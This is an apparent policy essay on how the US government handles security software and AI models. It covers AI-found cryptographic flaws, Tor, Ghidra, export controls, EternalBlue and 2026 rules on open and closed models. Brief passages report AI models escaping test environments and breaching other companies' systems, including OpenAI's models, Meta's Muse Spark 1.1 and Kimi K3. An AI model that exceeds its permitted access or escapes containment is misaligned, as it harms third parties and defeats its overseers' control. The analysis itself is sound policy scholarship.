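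They also say that the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" on December 2, but said in a joint notice with two other agencies the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if an attack is possible but still expensive, though outsiders can't tell without the details.

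Anthropic had handled its summer findings differently, by publishing them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of the standard cipher AES. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovered keys. Publishing was safe because neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the December flaws are in systems that people rely on.

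Inman would have liked this arrangement, because in the late 1970s the NSA read about new cryptography in journals and had to ask dozens of independent academics to show it their papers. In 2026 two companies came to the government first and agreed to keep quiet. Two companies can keep a secret much more easily than a whole field can, which is an argument for concentrating frontier AI in a few places. But the arrangement depends on nobody else having a model that can do the same.

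GCHQ's experience suggests that somebody else will soon find these flaws. Its lead lasted a few years when only a handful of academics were working on the problem. Two companies have now made such discoveries within months of each other, although they don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. The statement warns that American labs are not the only ones. The estimated gap of two to five months between open and closed models covers only released models. The models that found these flaws are unreleased, so open developers are further behind than that. Nobody outside the companies can estimate how far, because the companies are withholding the dates.

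The time needed for defence is easier to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the middle of 2027; they had previously planned to take several years. Most organisations have fewer engineers and less warning, and FREAK suggests that some will still be using the old methods in the 2040s. If the flaws affect encryption and not just digital signatures, changing methods won't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded. The large technology companies may well finish before open models catch up, but a small hospital probably won't unless its suppliers make the change for it.

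Public research has given the defenders new standards to move to. NIST chose these post-quantum standards through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world spent years attacking each other's proposals. Researchers in a secret programme can discover that a method is broken, but they can't easily supply a replacement that foreign banks and governments will trust, especially after NIST had to withdraw a random-number generator. Many of the people best placed to check a new standard also have no security clearance and will never get one.

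The private companies that made the December discoveries had a strong commercial reason to want the internet repaired. A classified government project might have found the same flaws with no outside party to press for a repair. The NSA is responsible for protecting American communications, but it also intercepts foreign ones, so it would have had a reason to leave the flaws unrepaired and exploit them.

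## Security software that states write, use and restrict

The NSA writes software for defence and spying. It has given some of its programs away and kept others secret, and in 2017 an unknown group published several of the secret ones. Other parts of the US government have paid outsiders to build security tools or tried to require licences for selling them abroad. This field therefore has examples of suppression, dependence and undercutting.

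### Why Tor needed other people's traffic

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its destination. In *The Secret History of Tor*, Collier gives the example of a spy abroad who sends an encrypted message to the CIA. The local internet provider can't read the message but can see the CIA's address and guess whom the sender works for. In 1995, according to the Tor Project, three researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory began looking for a way to hide the address too.

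Their method, onion routing, passes each message through a chain of computers called relays. The sender's software wraps the destination in three layers of encryption. The first relay removes one layer to reveal the second relay's address, and the second removes another to reveal the third's. The third removes the last layer and delivers the message. The first relay has the sender's address and the third has the destination's, but no relay has both.

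If only the Navy used such a network, anyone watching would know that all the traffic came from the Navy. Free Haven, a research project on anonymity, wrote in its slides that "you must carry traffic for others to protect yourself." Suppose foreign police know that one of the people they see connecting to the network is a spy. They could follow all of them if there were 20, but not if there were 20,000.

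The public also wouldn't trust a network that the Navy ran. The researchers therefore met in 1997 with cypherpunks, activists who wanted strong encryption for everyone, and the Tor Project became an independent nonprofit in 2006. The US government still pays for part of Tor, even though drug buyers use it as well as journalists. Keeping criminals out would require checking every user's identity, which would remove the anonymity that Tor is meant to provide.

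A government AGI project wouldn't depend on strangers in this way, because a secret model works just as well when nobody else uses it. But government analysts share one of the spy's problems, because when they use a company's hosted model, the company can see from their questions what their agency is interested in. If they run downloaded weights on their own machines, nobody outside sees the questions, so they don't need other users to hide among.

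### What the NSA gained from SELinux and Ghidra

In the 1990s, an agency that wanted a secure operating system for classified work often had to order a special "trusted" version of a commercial one. Red Hat, a company that sells Linux, says these versions were very expensive to make and had few customers to share the cost. The NSA wanted ordinary systems to include this protection. On December 22, 2000, it published Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), a set of additions to the free operating system Linux.

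A program can normally do whatever the person running it is allowed to do. SELinux adds a central policy that limits what each program can access, and neither the user nor the program can override it. An intruder who takes over a web server still can't use it to open the payroll files. The NSA describes SELinux as a demonstration of what such controls could do. Developers later built its design into mainstream Linux and adapted it for several other systems, so the agency could get the protection in standard products while others helped maintain it.

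Outsiders could accept code from an eavesdropping agency partly because they could read it. A government that published model weights would have more trouble earning that trust, because nobody could find the secret loyalties that Davidson and Hadshar fear just by reading the weights.

Ghidra, which the NSA released in March 2019, converts a program's machine instructions back into code a programmer can follow, so people can work out what the program does without its source code. Analysts use it to study malicious software. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Ghidra had already moved from classified use to unclassified work by military analysts and contractors. Rob Joyce, an NSA adviser, expected outsiders to write additions and help improve it.

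Axios' *NSA releases cybersecurity tool to the public* (2019) lists other benefits. The release improved the agency's image after the Snowden leaks, made attacks on Americans harder by helping researchers, and showed that the NSA was confident in the tools it kept secret. It probably also helped with recruitment. The NSA wrote in 2023 that Ghidra had become a staple of college courses. If the agency's own account is even roughly true, some recruits arrive already knowing how to use an NSA tool, much as radio amateurs arrived in 1917 knowing Morse code.

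Attackers can also use Ghidra to look for flaws in other people's programs. But they could already buy commercial tools that did this, so the release added little to what they could do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had outsiders write security software through the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, explains that teams built systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in real programs without human help. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) names Team Atlanta as the winner, and the first prize was $4 million.

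All seven finalists published their systems under open-source licences, as DARPA had announced before the final. The systems check open-source programs that hospitals, power plants and water systems rely on. Volunteers maintain many of these programs and have no money for security products. Andrew Carney, who managed the competition, told CyberScoop that he hoped developers would use the technology while writing code. ARPA-H, the federal health research agency that helped run the competition, also wanted other people to experiment with the systems and improve them. DARPA could have kept the systems secret and searched the code itself, but it would have had to persuade thousands of maintainers to accept its fixes.

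Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, uses the release to argue for open-weight models, pointing out that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model can't protect billions of devices. The point about cost is a good one, but DARPA's decision only partly supports his argument, because the published systems are programs that direct language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their technology but kept their weights. Anyone who runs one of the published systems still needs a model, and a company that hosts one may charge too much or refuse the work. The public tools will therefore be more useful if strong open models are available to use with them.

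The release also carried a risk, because an attacker can use the part that finds flaws and ignore the part that repairs them. Developers do have one advantage in that they can search their code for flaws before they release it.

### The export rule that caught defenders

After the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, it became clear that repressive governments had used Western commercial software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France took the problem to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software" to its list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that the list isn't binding. Each country writes its own rules, which usually require sellers to get a licence.

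The definition covered software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to either extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" so that it would carry out instructions from outside. This describes spyware well, but it also describes the small programs that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. Symantec and other security companies said the definition covered some of their protective products too.

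The group didn't control intrusion software itself. It controlled the products that work with it and the "technology" for developing it, and in export law technology includes information. These were the phrases that caused trouble for defenders:

| Wording in 2013 | Whom it caught | Change in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | Companies that sell penetration-testing tools, which customers use to attack their own networks and find weak points | "Command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with" |
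| "Technology" for the "development" of intrusion software | Researchers who explain a flaw to someone abroad or send a working demonstration | An exemption for reporting flaws and responding to attacks |

The US Commerce Department published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), in the Federal Register in May 2015. It covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused one for anything that could exploit a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Hinck adds that researchers might have needed a licence even to share an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw, with a foreign citizen. A company in Boston could therefore have needed a licence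 before one of its engineers discussed an exploit with a foreign colleague.

Almost 300 comments arrived, many of them hostile. EFF objected that researchers use the same tools to demonstrate a flaw as to develop a zero-day for sale, and that only the price tag distinguishes the results. Dave Aitel, whose company sold penetration-testing tools, told The Christian Science Monitor that the rules were hostile to security engineers and researchers. A computer scientist at Dartmouth College told the department that its attempts to clarify the draft had not solved the problem (Bratus, 2015). Cisco and Google joined the opposition, and the department withdrew the draft in late July, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

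Privacy International, which had campaigned against spyware exports, was among those who thought the critics had misread the text. Its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) said that the controls did not restrict research into exploits or their sale. The 2013 list did not cover finished exploits, but the researchers were more worried about the entry on technology, and the Commerce Department's own explanation gave them good reason. EFF noted that the British version did not affect reports of flaws, so part of the problem was American drafting. The American draft never took effect, so nobody can say how much harm it would have done.

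The United States failed to persuade the other members to narrow the wording in 2016, but succeeded in 2017 with technical advice from security experts including Katie Moussouris. Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers who disclose flaws or respond to incidents would no longer need to worry about licences. The resulting exemption applies to people who report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or who analyse it with them. A researcher can tell a foreign software company about a flaw in its product, but can't rely on the exemption to sell the same information to a spyware company.

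The Commerce Department's 2021 rule adopted the new wording and let companies export the controlled items to most countries without a licence, but kept restrictions on government buyers in many countries. Companies also need a licence if they have reason to know that the buyer will break into computers without the owners' consent. The department expected 170 extra licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour, at a total cost of $2,520. That estimate excludes lawyers' fees and lost sales, but it suggests that the rule is far narrower than the 2015 draft. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Mohawk Global (2022), more than eight years after the original agreement.

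The 2015 draft based its controls mostly on what software could do, and defenders' tools do many of the same things as attackers' tools. The final rule depends more on who is buying the software and why. That works for a company that negotiates each sale, but not for someone who posts a program online for everyone. The rule does not cover published software.

### EternalBlue

The NSA also kept programs for breaking into other people's computers. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and former officials later told reporters that the agency had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on April 14, 2017, and nobody has publicly established how the group got it. Microsoft had repaired the flaw a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed the update.

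On May 12, WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England, hospitals and clinics cancelled around 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage range from several hundred million dollars to $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

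NotPetya followed on June 27. The two governments attributed it to the Russian military, which had aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk alone lost up to $300 million, and the White House estimated total damage at more than $10 billion. EternalBlue doesn't account for all of this damage, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach computers that already had Microsoft's update.

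EternalBlue badly damaged the claim that a state can hold a dangerous capability safely. The NSA has more experience of keeping secrets than almost any other organisation, yet it lost a program that two hostile states then used against hospitals and companies. WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it, so even if the NSA warned Microsoft in time to release a patch, as a defender of the agency could argue, that did not prevent the attacks. The time defenders need, called D in the earlier comparison with the lag of open models, has to include the months people take to install an update.

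Stolen model weights could be worse than EternalBlue, which stops working on a computer once its owner installs the update, because a model that finds flaws could keep finding new ones. A very large model is harder to steal unnoticed, though, because its weights take up far more space than an exploit. Besides guarding against spies, a government project would also have to contain the model itself. OpenAI called its models' breach of Hugging Face during a test "unprecedented", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026).

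### How the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw

When a federal agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the government can tell the maker or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. It decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current rules the White House published in November 2017. The agency first reports the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, which informs the other agencies involved. Any agency with an interest in the flaw can argue for disclosing it or keeping it secret. A board that includes the Commerce and Treasury departments as well as the intelligence agencies tries to agree and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

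The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely somebody else is to find the flaw. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it has to reconsider every year. Some flaws never reach the board, because agreements with foreign partners or contractors forbid the agency to disclose them.

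The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agency would naturally keep the most useful flaws, such as the one EternalBlue exploited.

A government has much less reason to keep a software flaw secret if it expects others to find it soon. If outsiders find 5% of the government's remaining secret flaws each year, they will have found about 23% of them after five years (1 − 0.95⁵). If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, they would have found about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). These rates are illustrative, but Anthropic and OpenAI's separate discoveries of weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 suggest that the true rate is rising.

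An AGI project might also find more flaws in a week than a committee could discuss in a year. The government would then have to either adopt a general rule or exempt the project. A rule such as disclosing every flaw unless an agency objects within a few days would probably favour disclosure. An exemption would let the people who want to use the flaws decide whether to disclose them.

### What states chose to publish

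Some of the published programs can also be misused, since Tor protects criminals and Ghidra helps people look for ways to attack. Even so, the US government lost little by publishing them. Tor hides official users better as more people join it, SELinux improved the security of the commercial systems that agencies buy, and the AI Cyber Challenge systems repair code that the whole country relies on. But EternalBlue would have become almost useless once Microsoft knew about the flaw and customers installed the patch, so the NSA kept it secret until it lost control of it. These examples are all American and include only programs that the government published or failed to protect, so they may not be typical.

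By the same reasoning, a government would publish a model that only repairs software and withhold one that finds flaws it wants to exploit. The NSA could decide separately about Ghidra and EternalBlue because they were different programs. But a single capable model may be able to do both jobs, and fine-tuning can remove any safeguards that limit it to repairs. To give defenders the full benefit of such a model, officials must either accept that attackers will get it too or offer it only through a service that the government or a company controls.

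## United States controls on closed and open models, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026 the US government tightened its control over the strongest closed models and left American open-weight developers almost entirely alone. It restricted Chinese open models mainly by refusing to buy them. Open models faced fewer controls, even though published weights cannot be recalled, because they had powerful supporters in American industry and because export law makes it hard to control something a developer has already made public.

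### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, issued the first export rule on model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule was part of a framework that also limited sales of AI chips abroad. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the control on weights as applying to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Dual-use" models have both civilian and military uses.

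According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, and companies needed permission to send these models' weights to a broad set of countries. If each chip in one of the 10,000-chip clusters that the ATOM Project wants performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster would take about 290 days to reach that threshold. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the threshold was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

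Published weights were exempt at any size, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms. Closed models weaker than the best open one were also exempt, because there was little point in guarding them when anyone could download a better model. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export their own closed weights to most places without a licence.

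BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered model weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, but only weights in the same controlled category. That category excluded published weights, so a Chinese company could take its model out of the rule by publishing it.

*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of these exemptions. That is a fair description of the effect it would have had in 2025, when few models, if any, were above the threshold. The exemption for weaker closed models would have mattered more later, because each improvement in the best open model would have raised the level below which closed models were exempt.

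On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. The withdrawal left export law without a category for model weights, and the government needed one a year later.

### The June 2026 order and the letter to Anthropic

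On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The NSA director would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

The order also called for a voluntary framework for developers of these models. A developer could ask whether a model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials would help choose the partners, who would use the early access to protect critical infrastructure. The order separately directed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered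 models where appropriate.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The word "publication" would reassure someone about to post weights online, but the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers. The report also describes a June 5 memorandum in which the president directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The federal government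 was becoming more dependent on the closed labs while it looked for ways to supervise them.

On June 12 the Commerce Department used an existing power to send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide, including Americans.

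BIS calls this kind of letter an "is informed" notice. The agency can use one to tell a single company confidentially that the company now needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. This letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

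Harvard Law Review doubts that this was lawful. Releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an "export", but Fable's users only get answers to their questions and never see the weights or the source code. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

The government's best response is that customers can extract some of the technology through the service by distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled people can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. A hosted model's answers are probably even further from the technology.

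By the same reasoning, weights are much easier to control under export law than hosted access. Harvard Law Review quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls weights "the actual technology item itself". The government had therefore applied export law to hosted access, where its case was weakest. It would have had a much stronger case against a company that emailed Fable's weights to a foreign customer.

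Anthropic restored both models on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which calls the result a de facto licensing system. The term seems justified because both leading labs had restricted a model at the government's request within weeks of an order disclaiming licences. OpenAI may have complied willingly, but it had just seen what happened to its main competitor.

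### The August framework and its exemption for open models

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the beginning of August and showed it to technology companies at a White House meeting on August 4, but did not publish the text. The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it, so almost everything publicly known about the framework comes from the press.

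*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report, cites three anonymous people familiar with the policy. They said it would focus on top-tier products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The report doesn't limit the exemption to American open models. Nobody outside the process can check whether the policy's text defines "open" or lets officials end the exemption for a sufficiently capable model. In October, Conner listed the choice of covered models among the unresolved questions.

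Exempting open models makes some sense if they lag closed models by long enough for defenders to act on what officials learn from testing the closed ones. But at the lag Hugging Face estimates, an open model could pass a fixed threshold only months after the first closed one, and reviewers would then skip a model at least as capable as those they had recently examined.

Exempting open models also did not necessarily mean supporting them. That month, the White House published a national security technology strategy that listed 15 critical areas and 12 subfields of AI. Stan reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026) that the strategy's 24 pages never mention open weights. The White House described the lists as incomplete and still had to produce a separate plan for AI, so the omission may mean little.

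### Should the government test open models?

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, credits the exemption from testing partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models to retaliate for their developers' alleged distillation of American ones. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), he agrees with the campaign that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but thinks it went too far by winning the exemption.

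*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24 and hosted by Microsoft, sets out the campaign's case. Its signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. They argue that open weights let a business adapt a model to its own needs without depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. They also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that if everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company could affect the whole economy.

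Many of the signatories would profit from this policy, since Nvidia sells and cloud companies rent out the chips that open models run on, but Hugging Face's experience in July supports the letter's point about defenders. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. MacCarthy accepts its conclusion that governments shouldn't prohibit open weights. The letter also calls for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", so it is hard to use as an argument against testing.

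Brookings makes a broader case against rules that penalise open models. It argues that people outside the developer's staff can examine a model only if it is open. A model running on a rescue drone or an electric car also avoids the delay of sending data to a distant server. If regulation favoured closed models, a few companies might gain enough influence over their regulators to keep competitors out.

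The argument about inspection is stronger for ordinary software, because people can't read weights the way they read source code. Researchers can run thousands of tests on an open model, which is valuable, but the government would run similar tests under the framework. Concentration of power is a better reason for the exemption. A small developer might struggle to satisfy officials whom a large lab meets every week, though a high threshold would spare most small developers from review.

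MacCarthy mainly argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't make it safer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and under the exemption as reported, it could do so without the review that a closed version would face. Researchers also found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

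Critics reply that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also weaken closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning. This is true, but a closed developer can cut off a customer who does so. A better answer is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves before they begin. They would then learn what the model can do for someone who ignores its rules, which would help defenders even if the government could not stop the release.

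MacCarthy wants officials to have that power. He says mandatory reviews need a ban on models that fail them, and he rejects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey it. Most people download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. He compares a ban to gun control, which he thinks has improved public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

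The comparison is weaker for a model small enough to run on one computer, because people can share copies without a host. MacCarthy admits that foreign hosts and users are the real enforcement problem, and he proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage. That is a long-term plan, and until it works, a ban would mainly affect American businesses.

The government could test open models without banning them, however. It could ask Meta for access to Muse Spark 1.2 before publication, on the same voluntary terms it offers OpenAI. It couldn't expect early access from Moonshot, but it could test Kimi K3 the day the weights appeared. The case for exempting open models near the frontier from even this much testing seems weak.

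### What the government could lawfully do to published weights

If the US government reversed its policy on open models, its powers would depend on who was doing what. For example, a software company in Ohio might download a model made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from Hugging Face, fine-tune it on repair records using rented machines, and sell the resulting assistant to manufacturers. The company has no other dealings with DeepSeek.

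#### Export controls and the "published" exemption

Export controls do little to stop the company from getting the model, because a download from China brings information into the United States. They could apply when the company sends its own version abroad. If it posts the adapted weights online, it can rely on section 734.7 of the export regulations, which exempts published software. According to the Harvard Law Review, even Anthropic had a plausible claim to this exemption for its widely used hosted models. The company's claim is much stronger because anyone can download its weights.

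If the company keeps its weights private and sends them to a single factory in Germany, it can't use that exemption. It would still normally not need a licence, because the government withdrew the category for weights in 2025. BIS could require a licence from an individual company by sending it an "is informed" letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

The exemption for published software is a regulation, so BIS could also narrow it, as it did in 2020 when it kept control over certain computer files for making guns even after someone had posted them on the internet. A similar exception for powerful weights could stop the Ohio company from publishing its version and Meta from publishing a new base model. It would not stop DeepSeek from publishing in China. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. For a Chinese model, the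 obvious chokepoint is the supply of chips before training begins.

#### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. It doesn't generally forbid people to use what those organisations produce. In January 2025 the government added Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. Nvidia still adapted and published Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, and Hugging Face used it.

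The Ohio company could therefore fine-tune a DeepSeek model even if DeepSeek were on the list. It might need a licence to send DeepSeek a private, improved copy of the model, but probably not to post the same copy publicly.

#### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the government a more direct route, since it lets the president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. In 2019 President Trump used it to issue Executive Order 13873, which allows the Commerce Department to block information technology from foreign adversaries. According to Harvard Law Review, that order is a poor basis for the action against Anthropic, partly because it was designed for imports. Its focus on imports makes it much better suited to a Chinese model. In 2024 the department used this authority to ban American sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian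 company.

Such an order could forbid the Ohio company to acquire the DeepSeek model or keep using it. The company would probably obey, because it has customers and assets to protect. But it could challenge the order under the Berman Amendment, an exception in the emergency-powers law that bars the president from restricting "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

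Whether weights are informational material is unsettled. They literally contain information, and researchers study them, but most people use them as a working product, like antivirus software. The company Legion Legaltech raised the exception in a June 23, 2026, lawsuit over the Anthropic directive. Harvard Law Review finds it arguable that Fable and its answers qualify. The case for downloadable weights seems at least as good, since people publish and copy them as files. Congress could avoid the problem with a new law, because the amendment limits only the president's use of the emergency powers.

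#### Free speech

Even a new law would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Appeals courts treated source code as protected expression in the Bernstein and Junger cases, but no equivalent ruling settles whether model weights are protected. The Ohio company might argue that it has a right to receive the model as well as to publish its own version.

The government would probably cite the Supreme Court's decision of January 2025, which upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The Court relied mainly on the data that TikTok collected about its many American users. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' questions to servers in China. It would be a much weaker basis for banning the Ohio company's copy, which runs on rented American machines and doesn't need to contact DeepSeek. To ban that copy, the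 government would need evidence of some other danger, such as a hidden back door or serious help with weapons.

#### Liability for hosts

Officials might find it easier to act against Hugging Face and the cloud company than against thousands of fine-tuners. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act broadly protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, but not from federal criminal law. Courts have not settled how it applies to model weights. A business that runs the model and sells its answers would have a weaker claim to this protection, because its own machines produce the answers.

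The June executive order focused instead on users, directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This does not affect the Ohio company or its hosts unless they take part in a crime.

If Congress made hosts liable for harm from the models they store, Hugging Face would have to decide which models were worth the risk. It would earn almost nothing from the many models with few users and might remove anything it couldn't check cheaply. It would probably keep popular models from large companies. The Ohio company might still be able to find DeepSeek's original model, but a student's adaptation of it could disappear even if nobody had judged it dangerous.

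### The DeepSeek ban and other purchasing rules

The government has the most freedom to restrict AI models when it is the customer. Officials began restricting DeepSeek soon after its app became the most downloaded in the United States in late January 2025. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares their concerns about data to those behind the earlier federal ban on equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. At first, individual agencies decided for themselves whether to restrict DeepSeek.

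On October 20, 2026, DHS published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the order at length, says it was originally dated July 24. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places it in July, but Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates the secretary's letter to June 26. The ban had therefore existed for almost three months or longer before the public could read it.

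Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, they need DeepSeek for an essential task. The notice doesn't specify how to count the days. If the count starts on July 24, the period ended on September 22, four weeks before the notice was published in October. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but a supplier that learned of it from the notice would then have been too late to ask its customer to apply.

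Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores data in China, where the authorities can demand access to it. Those reasons don't apply to weights running on an agency's own machines. The order also says the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which could justify removing downloaded copies too, though "may" suggests this was more a precaution than a finding.

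The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Ohio company's assistant almost certainly fits that description, so a civilian agency would have to remove it or obtain an exception. The company could keep selling to private manufacturers. Under federal regulations (eCFR), supply-chain orders don't require private organisations to remove anything, except where an order applies to federal contractors and subcontractors. A manufacturer with a federal contract might therefore want to know which model the assistant uses.

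Udinmwen notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) that third-party products will be hard to track and that the order does not affect private computers or personal use. A fine-tuned model can be renamed and changed several times by different people, and its seller may not know which model it was built from. The order would be easier to enforce if every developer named the parent model, but a ban on certain parent models gives sellers a reason not to disclose them.

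DHS issued its order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that under this law DHS issues orders for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The DHS order therefore does not cover national security systems. Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Bot Mutiny.

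The government has also used the Act against an American closed lab. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court relied on a broad reading of the law to uphold the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The Pentagon's argument supports using open weights, which avoid this particular risk because the developer can't change or switch off a copy that an agency has downloaded and runs itself.

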